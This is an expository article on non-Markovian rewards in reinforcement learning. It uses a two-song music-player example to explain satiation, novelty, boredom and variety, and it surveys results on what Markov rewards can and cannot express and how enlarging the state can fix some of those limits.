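# Non-Markovian reward: representing boredom, satiation and variety in trained agents

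## Rewards, histories and the preferences at issue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Usually, a given move in a given situation earns the same reward whatever the agent did earlier. A non-Markovian reward also depends on the past. The term is named after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied random processes whose next step depends only on their current state.

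Many human preferences depend on the past in this way. *Subjective functions* (2025) gives food as an example of hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure with exposure. Rolls and colleagues reported in 1981 that when people repeatedly eat a food they like, they find it less pleasant and go on to eat less of it. People also tire of songs and jokes, and often enjoy them again after a break. Ordinary rewards do not express such preferences. Researchers have proposed several ways to express them, and disagree as much about what such a preference is as about how to program it.

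### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in a state, which describes the present situation, and picks an action. It receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. This model is called a Markov decision process, and Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, on it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

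The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time. Since an endless sum may be infinite, researchers commonly discount later rewards and add up r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The main alternative is to use the long-run average reward per step.

A Markov reward is a function of the state, of the state and action, or of the state, action and next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, adopt this definition and explicitly exclude history. One reason they give is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. A music player with only two songs, for example, has over a million possible histories after twenty plays. They also prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

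*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) traces the formal definition of non-Markovian reward to a 1996 paper by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. The version in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) differs from a Markov decision process only in that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as its input. The return is still a discounted sum.

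Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state records. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) describes an agent that sees an image of its current position. The image shows whether the agent is standing on an item, but not which items it has already visited. A reward for visiting all the items is therefore non-Markovian for that agent, but would be Markovian if the state also recorded which items it had visited.

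### Two songs

We use a small example throughout. A player chooses one of two songs at each step. Song A gives a reward of 10 when it is fresh and 5 when it was also the last song played. Song B gives 8 when fresh and 4 when repeated. The first play of the evening counts as fresh.

Repeating A pays 10, 5, 5, 5 and so on, which averages 5 per play in the long run. Repeating B averages 4. Alternating pays 10, 8, 10, 8 and so on, which averages 9. No schedule has a higher long-run average, because every fresh play is a change of song. The fresh plays in any schedule therefore alternate between A and B and average 9, while each repeat pays at most 5. Discounting does not change the ranking. With γ = 0.9, repeating A returns 55 and alternating returns about 90.5.

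The example doesn't require foresight either. An agent that takes the larger payoff at each step starts with A (10 against 8), moves to B (8 against 5), returns to A (10 against 4) and keeps alternating. It only needs some way to keep track of which song came last.

### Where history can enter

In the two-song example, only the reward depends on past choices, since either song is available at every step. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, define their problem the same way, as an ordinary Markov environment with a reward that depends on the sequence of states. What an agent learns about the environment's dynamics stays true however the history has changed the reward, so their algorithm learns the dynamics once and reuses them. On their benchmarks, it needed ten to a hundred times fewer samples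 than methods that ignore this separation. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, makes the same distinction in decision theory, where the physical state can be Markov while a person's tastes depend on past consumption, for instance through a habit.

Environments can have memory too. Suppose the player's machine jammed whenever someone chose the same song three times running. That would be a fact about what happens next, regardless of what anyone wanted. Murjani and Patel (2026) study such environments in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*. In one example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. Because the planner never sends a shipment in that period, the records can never show whether lateness persists into it. Only an experiment could settle that. A designer who wants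 a reward with memory must instead specify what is wanted.

Some problems have both features. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chatbot. The user's next remark and satisfaction with the reply both depend on the whole conversation, since the meaning of a reply such as "yes" depends on what came before it.

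Memory in the policy is a property of how the agent chooses, and it can occur even when neither the reward nor the environment depends on history. In an ordinary Markov decision process, such memory gains nothing because, as Belomestny and colleagues note, some policy that uses only the current state is always optimal. With a history-dependent reward, memory can help a great deal. If the state does not record the last song, a memoryless player can only play one song forever or choose at random with fixed odds. The best odds are to play A five times in nine, which averages about 6.8 per play, compared with 9 for alternation.

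*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that seems to contradict this. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best policy with memory, even when the reward depends on history. But the paper's states include the time step, so a player can play A on odd steps and B on even ones without remembering anything.

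An observer who sees an agent alternate therefore cannot tell why it does so. The payoffs may fall with repetition, the machine may not allow repeats, or the policy may simply switch based on a count.

### Five preferences that look alike

Even when the cause does lie in the reward, several different preferences produce similar behaviour. Three questions separate them.

| Preference | Does the value recover with time? | Does it depend on what the agent knows? | Does it concern one choice or the whole pattern? |
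|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Yes | No | One choice |
| Diminishing returns | Not necessarily | No | One choice, given what came before |
| Novelty-seeking | Only if the agent forgets | Yes, on its memory | One choice |
| Boredom | Only if the activity offers something new again | Usually, on what is left to learn | The current activity |
| Variety | Nothing need have fallen | No | The whole pattern |

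Satiation is a fall in value after recent consumption, followed by recovery. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) model this simply in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. Each option has a satiation level. A play adds one unit to it, and a fixed fraction of the total carries over to the next step. The reward is a base value minus a multiple of the current level. Their model also includes random noise, but without it, a base value of 10, a multiple of 4 and a carry-over of one half give rewards of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5 for four plays of a song in a row. After one step of rest the song would give about 8.1, and after two about 9.1. The two-song example is a cruder version, in which the reward falls by the full amount at the first repeat and a single play of the other song restores it.

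Diminishing returns do not always recover. Prajapat and colleagues use the standard mathematical form, the submodular function, in which adding an item to a small collection raises the total value at least as much as adding it to a larger collection that contains the small one. Their example is a drone surveying gorilla nests. Once it has covered a region, images of the neighbouring ground add little, and waiting an hour does not make them informative again. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) lists coverage and path planning among the uses of such rewards. Recovery changes what the agent should do. If each song fell permanently to its lower value after one play, the best long schedule would play each song once and then repeat A, giving rewards of 10, 8 and then 5 forever, and the agent would have no reason to alternate.

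Novelty is unfamiliarity to a particular agent. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) treat a thing as novel if the agent finds no record in memory of having met it. Following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, they distinguish complete novelty (never met before) from long-term novelty (not met for days) and short-term novelty (not met for minutes). Long-term and short-term novelty can return as memory fades, so the recovery test alone does not separate novelty from satiation. The knowledge test does, because a listener who forgets a song can hear it as new, while someone who forgets having eaten lunch is still full.

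In psychology, boredom is an unpleasant, passing state. According to *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?*, it lowers the value of the ongoing activity and makes a person more sensitive to rewards in general, and so acts as a signal to explore. Bench and Lench (2013) argue in *On the Function of Boredom* that it serves to move people to new goals when the old one has stopped being worthwhile. Unlike novelty-seeking, it has no particular target. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes boredom as an undirected push away from situations that offer little information, and curiosity as a directed pull towards a source of it. In machine learning, the word refers to a signal or disposition with a similar effect, without implying that the agent feels anything. Barto and colleagues cite early work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others in which an agent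 earns a "curiosity reward" for learning. The agent avoids places where it has learned all it can or where there is nothing to learn, such as a television screen full of static.

Static can be novel without offering anything to learn, and Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on this difference in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. People searched for money in a maze of images, one part of which moved them at random among fifty states. An artificial agent that seeks information eventually loses interest in such a region, while one that seeks novelty keeps going back. Unlike Schmidhuber's agents, which get bored when they stop learning, the participants with the most money still to find kept going back, with no decline over four further rounds. A novelty-seeking model reproduced the main patterns in the data.

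Variety is a property of the whole pattern of choices. A listener may want a third of the evening to be jazz even if playing a jazz record doesn't change its value. No single choice satisfies or violates that wish. Researchers on consumer behaviour use "variety-seeking" more loosely. *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation* (2026) models variety-seeking recipe buyers with a counter that rises with each consecutive repeat, up to a cap, and drops to zero on a switch. The buyer's enjoyment falls in proportion to the counter. By the tests above, this is satiation with quick recovery. Satiation alone can produce varied behaviour. Liu and colleagues prove that when all options are identical and satiate in the same predictable way, the best schedule cycles through them. The two-song player also ends up with a varied programme, though its payoffs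 don't reward variety itself.

### The occupancy measure

Researchers describe a policy's overall behaviour by its occupancy measure, the share of time it is expected to spend on each state-action pair. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) uses the average version, in which this share is the pair's long-run frequency. That frequency does not exist for every policy. For example, if a player chooses A once, B ten times, A a hundred times and so on, the share of A never settles to a fixed value. The discounted version avoids this problem by giving step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that the weights sum to one.

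Write d(s,a) for the occupancy of action a in state s. If the reward is Markov, the expected reward at any step is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair at that step times its reward r(s,a). Averaging over steps with the same weights turns those probabilities into occupancies, and the expected return becomes

J = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a).

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) state this well-known result in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* for both the average and the discounted case (the latter rescaled by 1 − γ). The return is therefore linear in occupancy. Every hour spent on a given state-action pair is worth the same, and a policy whose occupancy lies halfway between those of two others earns a return halfway between theirs.

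Occupancy does not record the order in which an agent visits states and takes actions. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove that, under mild conditions, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy. In their smallest example, one policy repeats an action exactly n times and then stops. Its memoryless counterpart stops at random, with the probability set so that the expected discounted counts match. Both policies have the same expected return under any Markov reward, but only the memoryless policy's runs vary in length.

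Alternating between the two songs and choosing by fair coin toss both play A half the time and B half the time. Alternating averages a reward of 9, while the coin produces each of the four possible cases (fresh A, repeated A, fresh B, repeated B) a quarter of the time and averages 6.75. Because the songs' shares are the same under both policies, no function of those shares, linear or otherwise, can give both averages. The linear formula holds again once the state also records the last song.

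### Where the memory should sit

The views that follow differ on where to keep the record of the past. One puts it in the state, so that the reward can stay Markov. Another gives the reward a small memory of its own, called a reward machine, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes as keeping just enough history to make the reward Markov again. A third scores the occupancy measure as a whole instead of summing step-by-step rewards, an approach that suits variety better than satiation. Two more base the reward on something internal to the agent, either needs that fill and empty or the progress of its own learning. Some writers also ask whether a capable enough agent would become bored without any of these mechanisms. Several of these proposals can be formally translated into one another, but it is harder to say which of them still gives the right behaviour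 when the designer does not know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

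## The case that reward on states alone is not enough

Suppose the music player keeps no record of what it has played. Its state is then the same at every step, so a designer writing a Markov reward has only two numbers to choose, one for playing A and one for playing B. If one number is higher, the best schedule is to play that option forever. If the numbers are equal, every schedule earns the same return, so no choice of numbers makes alternating between A and B better than every other schedule.

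Giving the policy a memory does not help, because a fresh play and a repeat still earn the same reward. With γ = 0.9, playing only A returns 10 times A's reward, and playing only B returns 10 times B's. Alternating, starting with A, returns about 5.26 times A's reward plus 4.74 times B's, which can never exceed the larger of the other two returns.

The example is evidence against a strong reading of the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. The hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Since 2021 several researchers have proved that Markov rewards cannot express some classes of tasks, though only some of those tasks involve variety or satiation.

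### What counts as a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward. They consider three forms the task might take:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set should be optimal, and every other policy should be worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice may rank some policies as great, others as good and others as bad, and leave some pairs unranked.
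- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** Alice may prefer one sequence of states and actions to another, whichever policy produced it.

The policies here are deterministic mappings from states to actions. A Markov reward expresses a task if the returns it gives from the starting state satisfy all of Alice's requirements. Abel and colleagues prove that each form of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

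A reward that depends only on the current song cannot represent some preferences over trajectories, even trajectories of just two plays. Suppose a listener ranks A-then-B and B-then-A above A-then-A and B-then-B. Song B must earn more reward than song A for A-then-B to beat A-then-A. But song A must earn more than song B for B-then-A to beat B-then-B, which contradicts the first requirement.

The paper's simplest example for policies is a grid where the agent may move in any direction but should always keep to the same one. The state is the agent's position, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell and all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so an agent that turns at each step does just as well.

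The random start matters because, if an agent always starts in the same cell and never slips, its position shows which way it has been moving. If it has kept to the rule and is now two cells to the right of the start, it must have been moving right. A reward could then favor continuing right along that row, up along that column, and so on. The task would fail only on a technicality, because policies that differ only in cells the agent never reaches have the same return, so a reward cannot rank one above the other.

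### The XOR task

Abel and colleagues' central example has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. They compare it to XOR, the logical "exclusive or". For example, suppose a music player chooses between two songs each morning and evening. The listener wants the evening song to differ from the morning one, but does not mind which comes first. Evening follows morning whichever song is played, so the player's actions do not affect the next state.

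Write m for the total discounted weight of all the mornings and e for that of all the evenings. The return from playing song x every morning and song y every evening is

V(x,y) = m · r(morning, x) + e · r(evening, y).

Adding up the returns of the two good schedules uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding up the returns of the two bad ones. Therefore

V(A,B) + V(B,A) = V(A,A) + V(B,B).

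If both good schedules are optimal, with return V\*, the left side equals 2V\*. Neither bad schedule can return more than V\*, so both must return exactly V\*, which makes them optimal too. Even if the good schedules differ in value, they cannot both return more than each bad schedule, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

When actions do affect the next state, the values no longer add up as simply, but the task remains inexpressible whatever the transitions or discount factor. Abel and colleagues show that a reward can single out a set of policies only if the set is connected, meaning that any member can be turned into any other by changing the action in one state at a time without leaving the set. The two good schedules differ in both states, and changing the action in only one state produces a bad schedule, so the set is not connected.

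A Markov reward can express "A every morning and B every evening". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any deterministic policy that is stationary, meaning that it maps states to actions in the same way at every step, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But the reward cannot also express that the listener would be just as happy with B in the morning and A in the evening. A designer who controls both choices can pick one order, but the limitation matters in practice when someone else chooses the morning song, because the right evening song then depends on a choice that the state does not record.

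### Finding a reward, or proving that none exists

For a given environment and task, a computer can settle the question. The method that Abel and colleagues propose uses the linear link between return and occupancy, here measured as a policy's discounted visits to each state and action. The rewards are the unknowns in a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

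1. Compute the discounted visits for each acceptable policy.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and compute their visits as well.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and require each fringe policy to fall short of them by at least a margin ε.
4. Make ε as large as possible. If it is positive, the solution is a suitable reward. If not, none exists.

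Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. A path of improvements from a bad policy to a good one must pass through the fringe, so a reward that ranks the fringe below the acceptable policies ranks every other bad policy below them too. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but two acceptable ones have at most 16 neighbours between them. In the XOR task, the constraints require each bad schedule to score at least ε below the good ones. The two good schedules have the same total score as the two bad ones, so ε cannot be positive.

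The method runs in polynomial time, but only if the designer can use any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that a version where rewards must come from a finite list is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known or expected.

They then ran the program on random tasks, with 200 sets of acceptable policies for each data point. The environments usually had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and the sets usually held two policies. In nearly all conditions, some sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the sets grew, and fell most strikingly as the policies in a set became more different from one another. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies had to beat all the others but did not have to tie with each other.

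These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. They do not show how common such tasks are in practice, because the sets were random rather than chosen for a purpose. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on their choice of environments. The effect of spread is still relevant to variety, because a listener who wants change and does not mind which songs provide it will accept schedules that have little in common.

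### More than one number

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the reward Markov but makes it a list of numbers, and counts a policy as acceptable if its return for each number reaches a set minimum. Two numbers are enough for the XOR task. Song A earns (0, 0), song B earns (1, −1), and the minimum returns are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of plays of B must lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, playing B only in the mornings gives about 5.3 and only in the evenings about 4.7, so both schedules pass. Always playing B gives 10 and never playing it gives 0, so both fail.

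Miura proves that a reward with enough numbers can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no policy in one group has the same occupancy as a policy in the other. The guarantee does not cover policies that choose at random. A player that tosses a fair coin each morning and evening scores 5 and passes, although it repeats the morning's song half the time. Adding more numbers cannot exclude it, because its occupancy lies exactly halfway between those of the two good schedules, and by Miura's theorem no set of minimum returns can accept two policies and reject a mixture of them. This kind of reward can therefore prevent monotony without ensuring that the evening's song differs from the morning's.

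### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, which is stricter than requiring it to make the right policies optimal. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the designer needs the reward to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

They first consider tasks with several reward functions and prove that a single Markov reward can replace the set only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising whichever objective scores lowest, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study strict priority further and identify a condition under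 which preferences need a two-dimensional reward, with the second dimension used only to break ties in the first.

Maximising the worst-served objective comes closest to variety. Suppose one reward counts plays of song A, another counts plays of song B, and the designer wants the smaller total to be as large as possible. Under a weighted sum of the two rewards, either playing A forever is best, playing B forever is best, or every choice is equally good. Skalse and Abate explain that a weighted sum fails because the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. But the objective compares only expected totals, not the order of plays. With γ = 0.9, choosing each song by a fair coin flip gives both songs an expected total of 5, while alternating gives 5.26 and 4.74, so the coin scores slightly better. The theorem therefore applies to variety as a balance between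 options, but does not address satiation.

Skalse and Abate also consider risk aversion. A cautious person may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution with a concave function of the total reward, which rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a shift and a change of scale. A Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the usual concave functions.

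Diminishing returns have the same concave shape, but the theorem does not cover the kind that produces variety. When outcomes are certain, an increasing concave function of the total ranks trajectories exactly as the total does, so it gives no reason to change songs. To obtain variety, the designer would have to apply the curve to each song's total separately, and the theorem on several objectives is an obstacle to this.

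The risk theorem also compares all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including impossible ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it can fail when the comparison is limited to trajectories that are possible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, for example, only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the whole history and a Markov reward can reproduce any function of the return.

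Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and reward the agent accordingly. But they prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. The result matters for avoiding irreversible side effects, but not for satiation or variety.

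### Objectives with different discount factors

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from an agent that can either work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares mostly about playing today. Work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

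| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It keeps postponing work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. If objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov way of combining them meets all three of the following conditions. First, each objective and the combined preference satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. Second, the combined preference is indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is. Third, what the agent prefers today for tomorrow is what it will prefer tomorrow.

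The reason is that some plans are equally good for play and differ only in work, so the combined preference must compare them using the discount rate for work. Other plans differ only in play, and it must compare those using the rate for play. It can do both only if the two rates are equal, in which case an ordinary weighted sum is enough.

Pitis lets the weight on each objective change with history, which requires one extra number per objective. On the first day, play and work have equal weight. Playing gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, because it delays a lifetime of work, worth 3.0, by a day, so the agent plays. On the second day, the weight on play relative to work has fallen to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Playing now gains only 0.28 and still loses 0.3, so the agent works.

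With fixed discount factors, the new weights depend only on how many steps have passed. The agent's behaviour looks like satiation because it plays once and then loses interest, but it would lose interest at the same rate if it had worked on the first day, and its interest would never recover. In a later example, Pitis includes a reward closer to satiation, which the agent earns for play only if it has not played for a certain number of steps. Pitis assumes this non-Markovian reward rather than deriving it from the theorem.

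The theorem also requires an agent's preferences to stay consistent over time, a condition that Pitis does not fully endorse. Under this condition, the agent's preferences at the first step govern everything it does later, even if its priorities have since changed.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer might look for something more expressive. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can, in every finite environment. Five of the methods can each express a ranking that the other four cannot:

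| Method | How it scores a policy | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that depend on a finite memory | A tiny change in the policy can only change the score slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a statement built from terms such as "always" and "eventually" comes true | It cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
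| Limit-average reward | The long-run average of Markov rewards | It ignores differences confined to a finite opening period |
| Regularised reward | Discounted Markov rewards, less a penalty based on the policy's action probabilities | The penalty takes no account of what the agent did earlier |
| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected Markov return | Policies with equal expected returns always tie |

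An example of the limit on reward machines is an agent that earns 1 per step while it stays in a room and nothing once it has left for good. If it never leaves, its long-run average reward is 1. If it has any fixed chance of leaving at each step, however small, the average is 0. A discounted sum changes smoothly as that chance approaches zero, so neither a Markov reward nor a reward machine can reproduce this jump from 0 to 1. The limit matters for goals about the indefinite future, but it hardly matters for modeling a listener who is tired of a song.

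Regularising the reward with a penalty on predictable choices can make a coin toss between the two songs better than playing one song forever, even when the state records nothing. The penalty still cannot favour alternation, because the coin's next choice is as random after A as after B.

Several more abstract methods are more expressive. One assigns a number to each complete trajectory, which would suit the two-song listener well. But this method cannot express a goal that something happen with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for going higher, because raising the value of an outcome always rewards making it more likely. An arbitrary ordering of policies can, by definition, express any preference among them, but the designer has to supply the whole ordering.

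Subramani and colleagues conclude that no method is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove the claims about expressiveness, but the claim about optimisation is their judgement, and they leave the trade-off between the two for later work. The judgement is plausible. For example, a method that combines several Markov rewards can match any function of the occupancy measure, but the proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 48 rewards for an environment with only four states and three actions.

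### What the proofs hold fixed

Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which may be random but cannot use memory. This suits common algorithms such as Q-learning, but it excludes alternation from the comparison when the player has a single state. Their finding that functions of occupancy are as expressive as functions of the full probability distribution over trajectories also depends on this restriction. It fails once policies can use memory because, as Laroche and colleagues found, two policies can then share an occupancy but produce different trajectories.

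Abel and colleagues also assume stationary policies, but relaxing that assumption does not remove the difficulty. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a later result by Bowling and colleagues that allows policies with memory and a discount that varies from step to step. Under that result, a Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. The fifth axiom concerns adding the same step before two different futures. If both futures follow from the same state, a Markov reward can scale the difference between them but cannot reverse it. Satiation does reverse it. At first, a play of A is worth 10 and a play of B is worth 8, but after a play of A, another play of A is worth 5 and a play of B is still worth 8.

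The more important assumption is that the designer cannot change the state. Abel and colleagues take the states and actions as given. In response to the suggestion that reward could depend on history, they ask whether the state would then have to change too, and leave the question to future work. Skalse and Abate also hold the states fixed when they ask whether one reward can replace several. Pitis's impossibility theorem already allows policies with memory, but it also no longer applies once the state includes the extra number for each objective. Haskell derives the smallest such addition from the preferences. In the example of the two songs, the state only needs to record which song came last. The two futures that follow a play of A then start from a different state, so the reversed preference between them no longer violates the axiom.

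## The case that a larger state is enough

Many of the impossibility proofs no longer apply if the designer can add information to the state, which researchers call state augmentation. In the two-song example, adding a record of the last song is enough. On this view, a preference that seems to depend on history is an ordinary preference about a situation that the designer has described in too little detail.

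### The reward hypothesis made precise

Sutton's statement of the reward hypothesis leaves terms such as "goals" and "purposes" undefined. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines each vague phrase. It defines a goal as a preference over lotteries, each of which yields one history or another with known probabilities. The environment limits which histories can happen but is not part of the goal. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the other policy's lottery over histories so far is never preferred to its own.

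They then ask what such a preference must be like. The first four conditions are the axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
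- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

A preference that meets these four has a utility function u, which gives every history a number so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. This already yields a reward of sorts. Let the reward for a step t after a history h be the utility that the step adds:

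r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising their sum serves the goal. But Bowling and colleagues point out that computing the rewards may require remembering the entire history.

Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes that burden. In terms of utility, it requires that for any step t and any two futures X and Y

u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) · [u(X) − u(Y)],

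where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. Because γ can vary from step to step, their theorem that the five axioms together guarantee a Markov reward covers discounted sums, long-run averages and tasks that end.

Satiation breaks this rule, as the two songs show. On a first play, A leads B by 2. A-then-A totals 15 and A-then-B totals 18, so γ(A) would have to be −1.5. B-then-A totals 18 and B-then-B totals 12, so γ(B) would have to be 3. Bowling and colleagues also consider a looser version of the axiom, which lets γ exceed 1 and requires only that a shared first step never change which future is better. Satiation breaks that version too, because A is the better song on a first play but B is better after a play of A.

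But the reward built from the first four axioms works, and the only history it needs here is the previous song, although the formula would let it depend on the whole evening. After one play of A, a second A adds 15 − 10 = 5 and a B adds 18 − 10 = 8. After one play of B, an A adds 10 and a second B adds 4.

Bowling and colleagues sort the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues in the same way. Some concern policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. These policies produce identical histories, so a goal that ranks one above the other is not a preference over histories, and the counterexample does not come from breaking an axiom. The XOR task, in which the evening song should differ from the morning one, breaks the fifth axiom. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) removes this counterexample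 with a simple procedure for constructing a new state. In the morning-and-evening version, the designer can split "evening" into "evening after A" and "evening after B", and give a reward of 1 for whichever song the listener did not hear that morning. With γ = 0.9, both good schedules then have a return of about 4.7 and both bad ones have a return of 0.

A larger state cannot fix a violation of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint on an expected total can violate independence. Suppose a listener wants as much enjoyment as possible, provided that the expected share of jazz is at least half. An all-pop evening gives an enjoyment of 10, an even mix gives 4 and an all-jazz evening gives 0. The constraint rules out all pop, so the mix is better. Now suppose the listener must choose between two coin tosses. Both give all jazz on heads, but on tails one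 gives all pop and the other gives the mix. Both meet the constraint, and the one with pop is better because its expected enjoyment is 5 rather than 2. Adding the same alternative to both options has reversed the preference. The histories already contain everything that happened, so a larger state has nothing to add. It therefore cannot capture some preferences about overall balance, although it can capture satiation.

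### Two songs with a record of the last one

Once the state records the last song, the designer needs four rewards:

| Last song played | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 |

The first play of the evening pays 10 or 8. Write V(A) for the return from alternating when A came last, and V(B) for the return when B came last. With γ = 0.9,

V(A) = 8 + 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = 10 + 0.9 V(A),

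which gives about 89.5 and 90.5. Repeating A once and then alternating returns 5 + 0.9 × 89.5, or about 85.5. Repeating B once returns 4 + 0.9 × 90.5, also about 85.5. Neither departure pays, and in a Markov decision process a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore find alternation, with no change to the algorithm.

The record must be available to the agent as well as to the reward function. Bowling and colleagues allow for what they call objective goals, where the designer sees more than the agent and computes the reward from that fuller view. A designer could keep the record of songs and use it to compute the four rewards correctly, but never show it to the agent. The reward is then Markov given what the designer sees, but the agent cannot obtain most of the available reward.

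Suppose this agent has no memory and plays A with probability p at every step. A play of A is a repeat with probability p, so A pays 10 − 5p on average. A play of B is fresh with probability p, so B pays 4 + 4p. The average over all plays is

p(10 − 5p) + (1 − p)(4 + 4p) = 4 + 10p − 9p²,

which is highest at p = 5/9, or about 56%, and gives the average of 6.8 mentioned earlier.

A naive learner may not manage even that. At p = 5/9, A gives an average reward of 7.2 and B gives 6.2, so an agent that compares the two averages will choose A more often. It doesn't account for how each extra play of A makes the next one more likely to be a repeat. The averages are equal at p = 2/3, where both songs give about 6.7.

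### Satiation as a stock that fills and drains

Recording the last song is enough for a preference that recovers fully after one other song. Real satiation builds up and fades, and economists modeled this before machine-learning researchers did. Liu and colleagues point to a 2007 paper by Manel Baucells and Rakesh Sarin, *Satiation in discounted utility*, which models satiation as a linear system for decisions about how much to consume. Consumption adds to a stock, part of the stock carries over to the next period, and a higher stock makes further consumption worth less. Economists also use a stock to model habits, but in those models past consumption raises the level a person is used to and makes going without harder to bear. In both kinds of model the past affects present enjoyment only through the stock, so a state that includes the stock needs no other record of past consumption.

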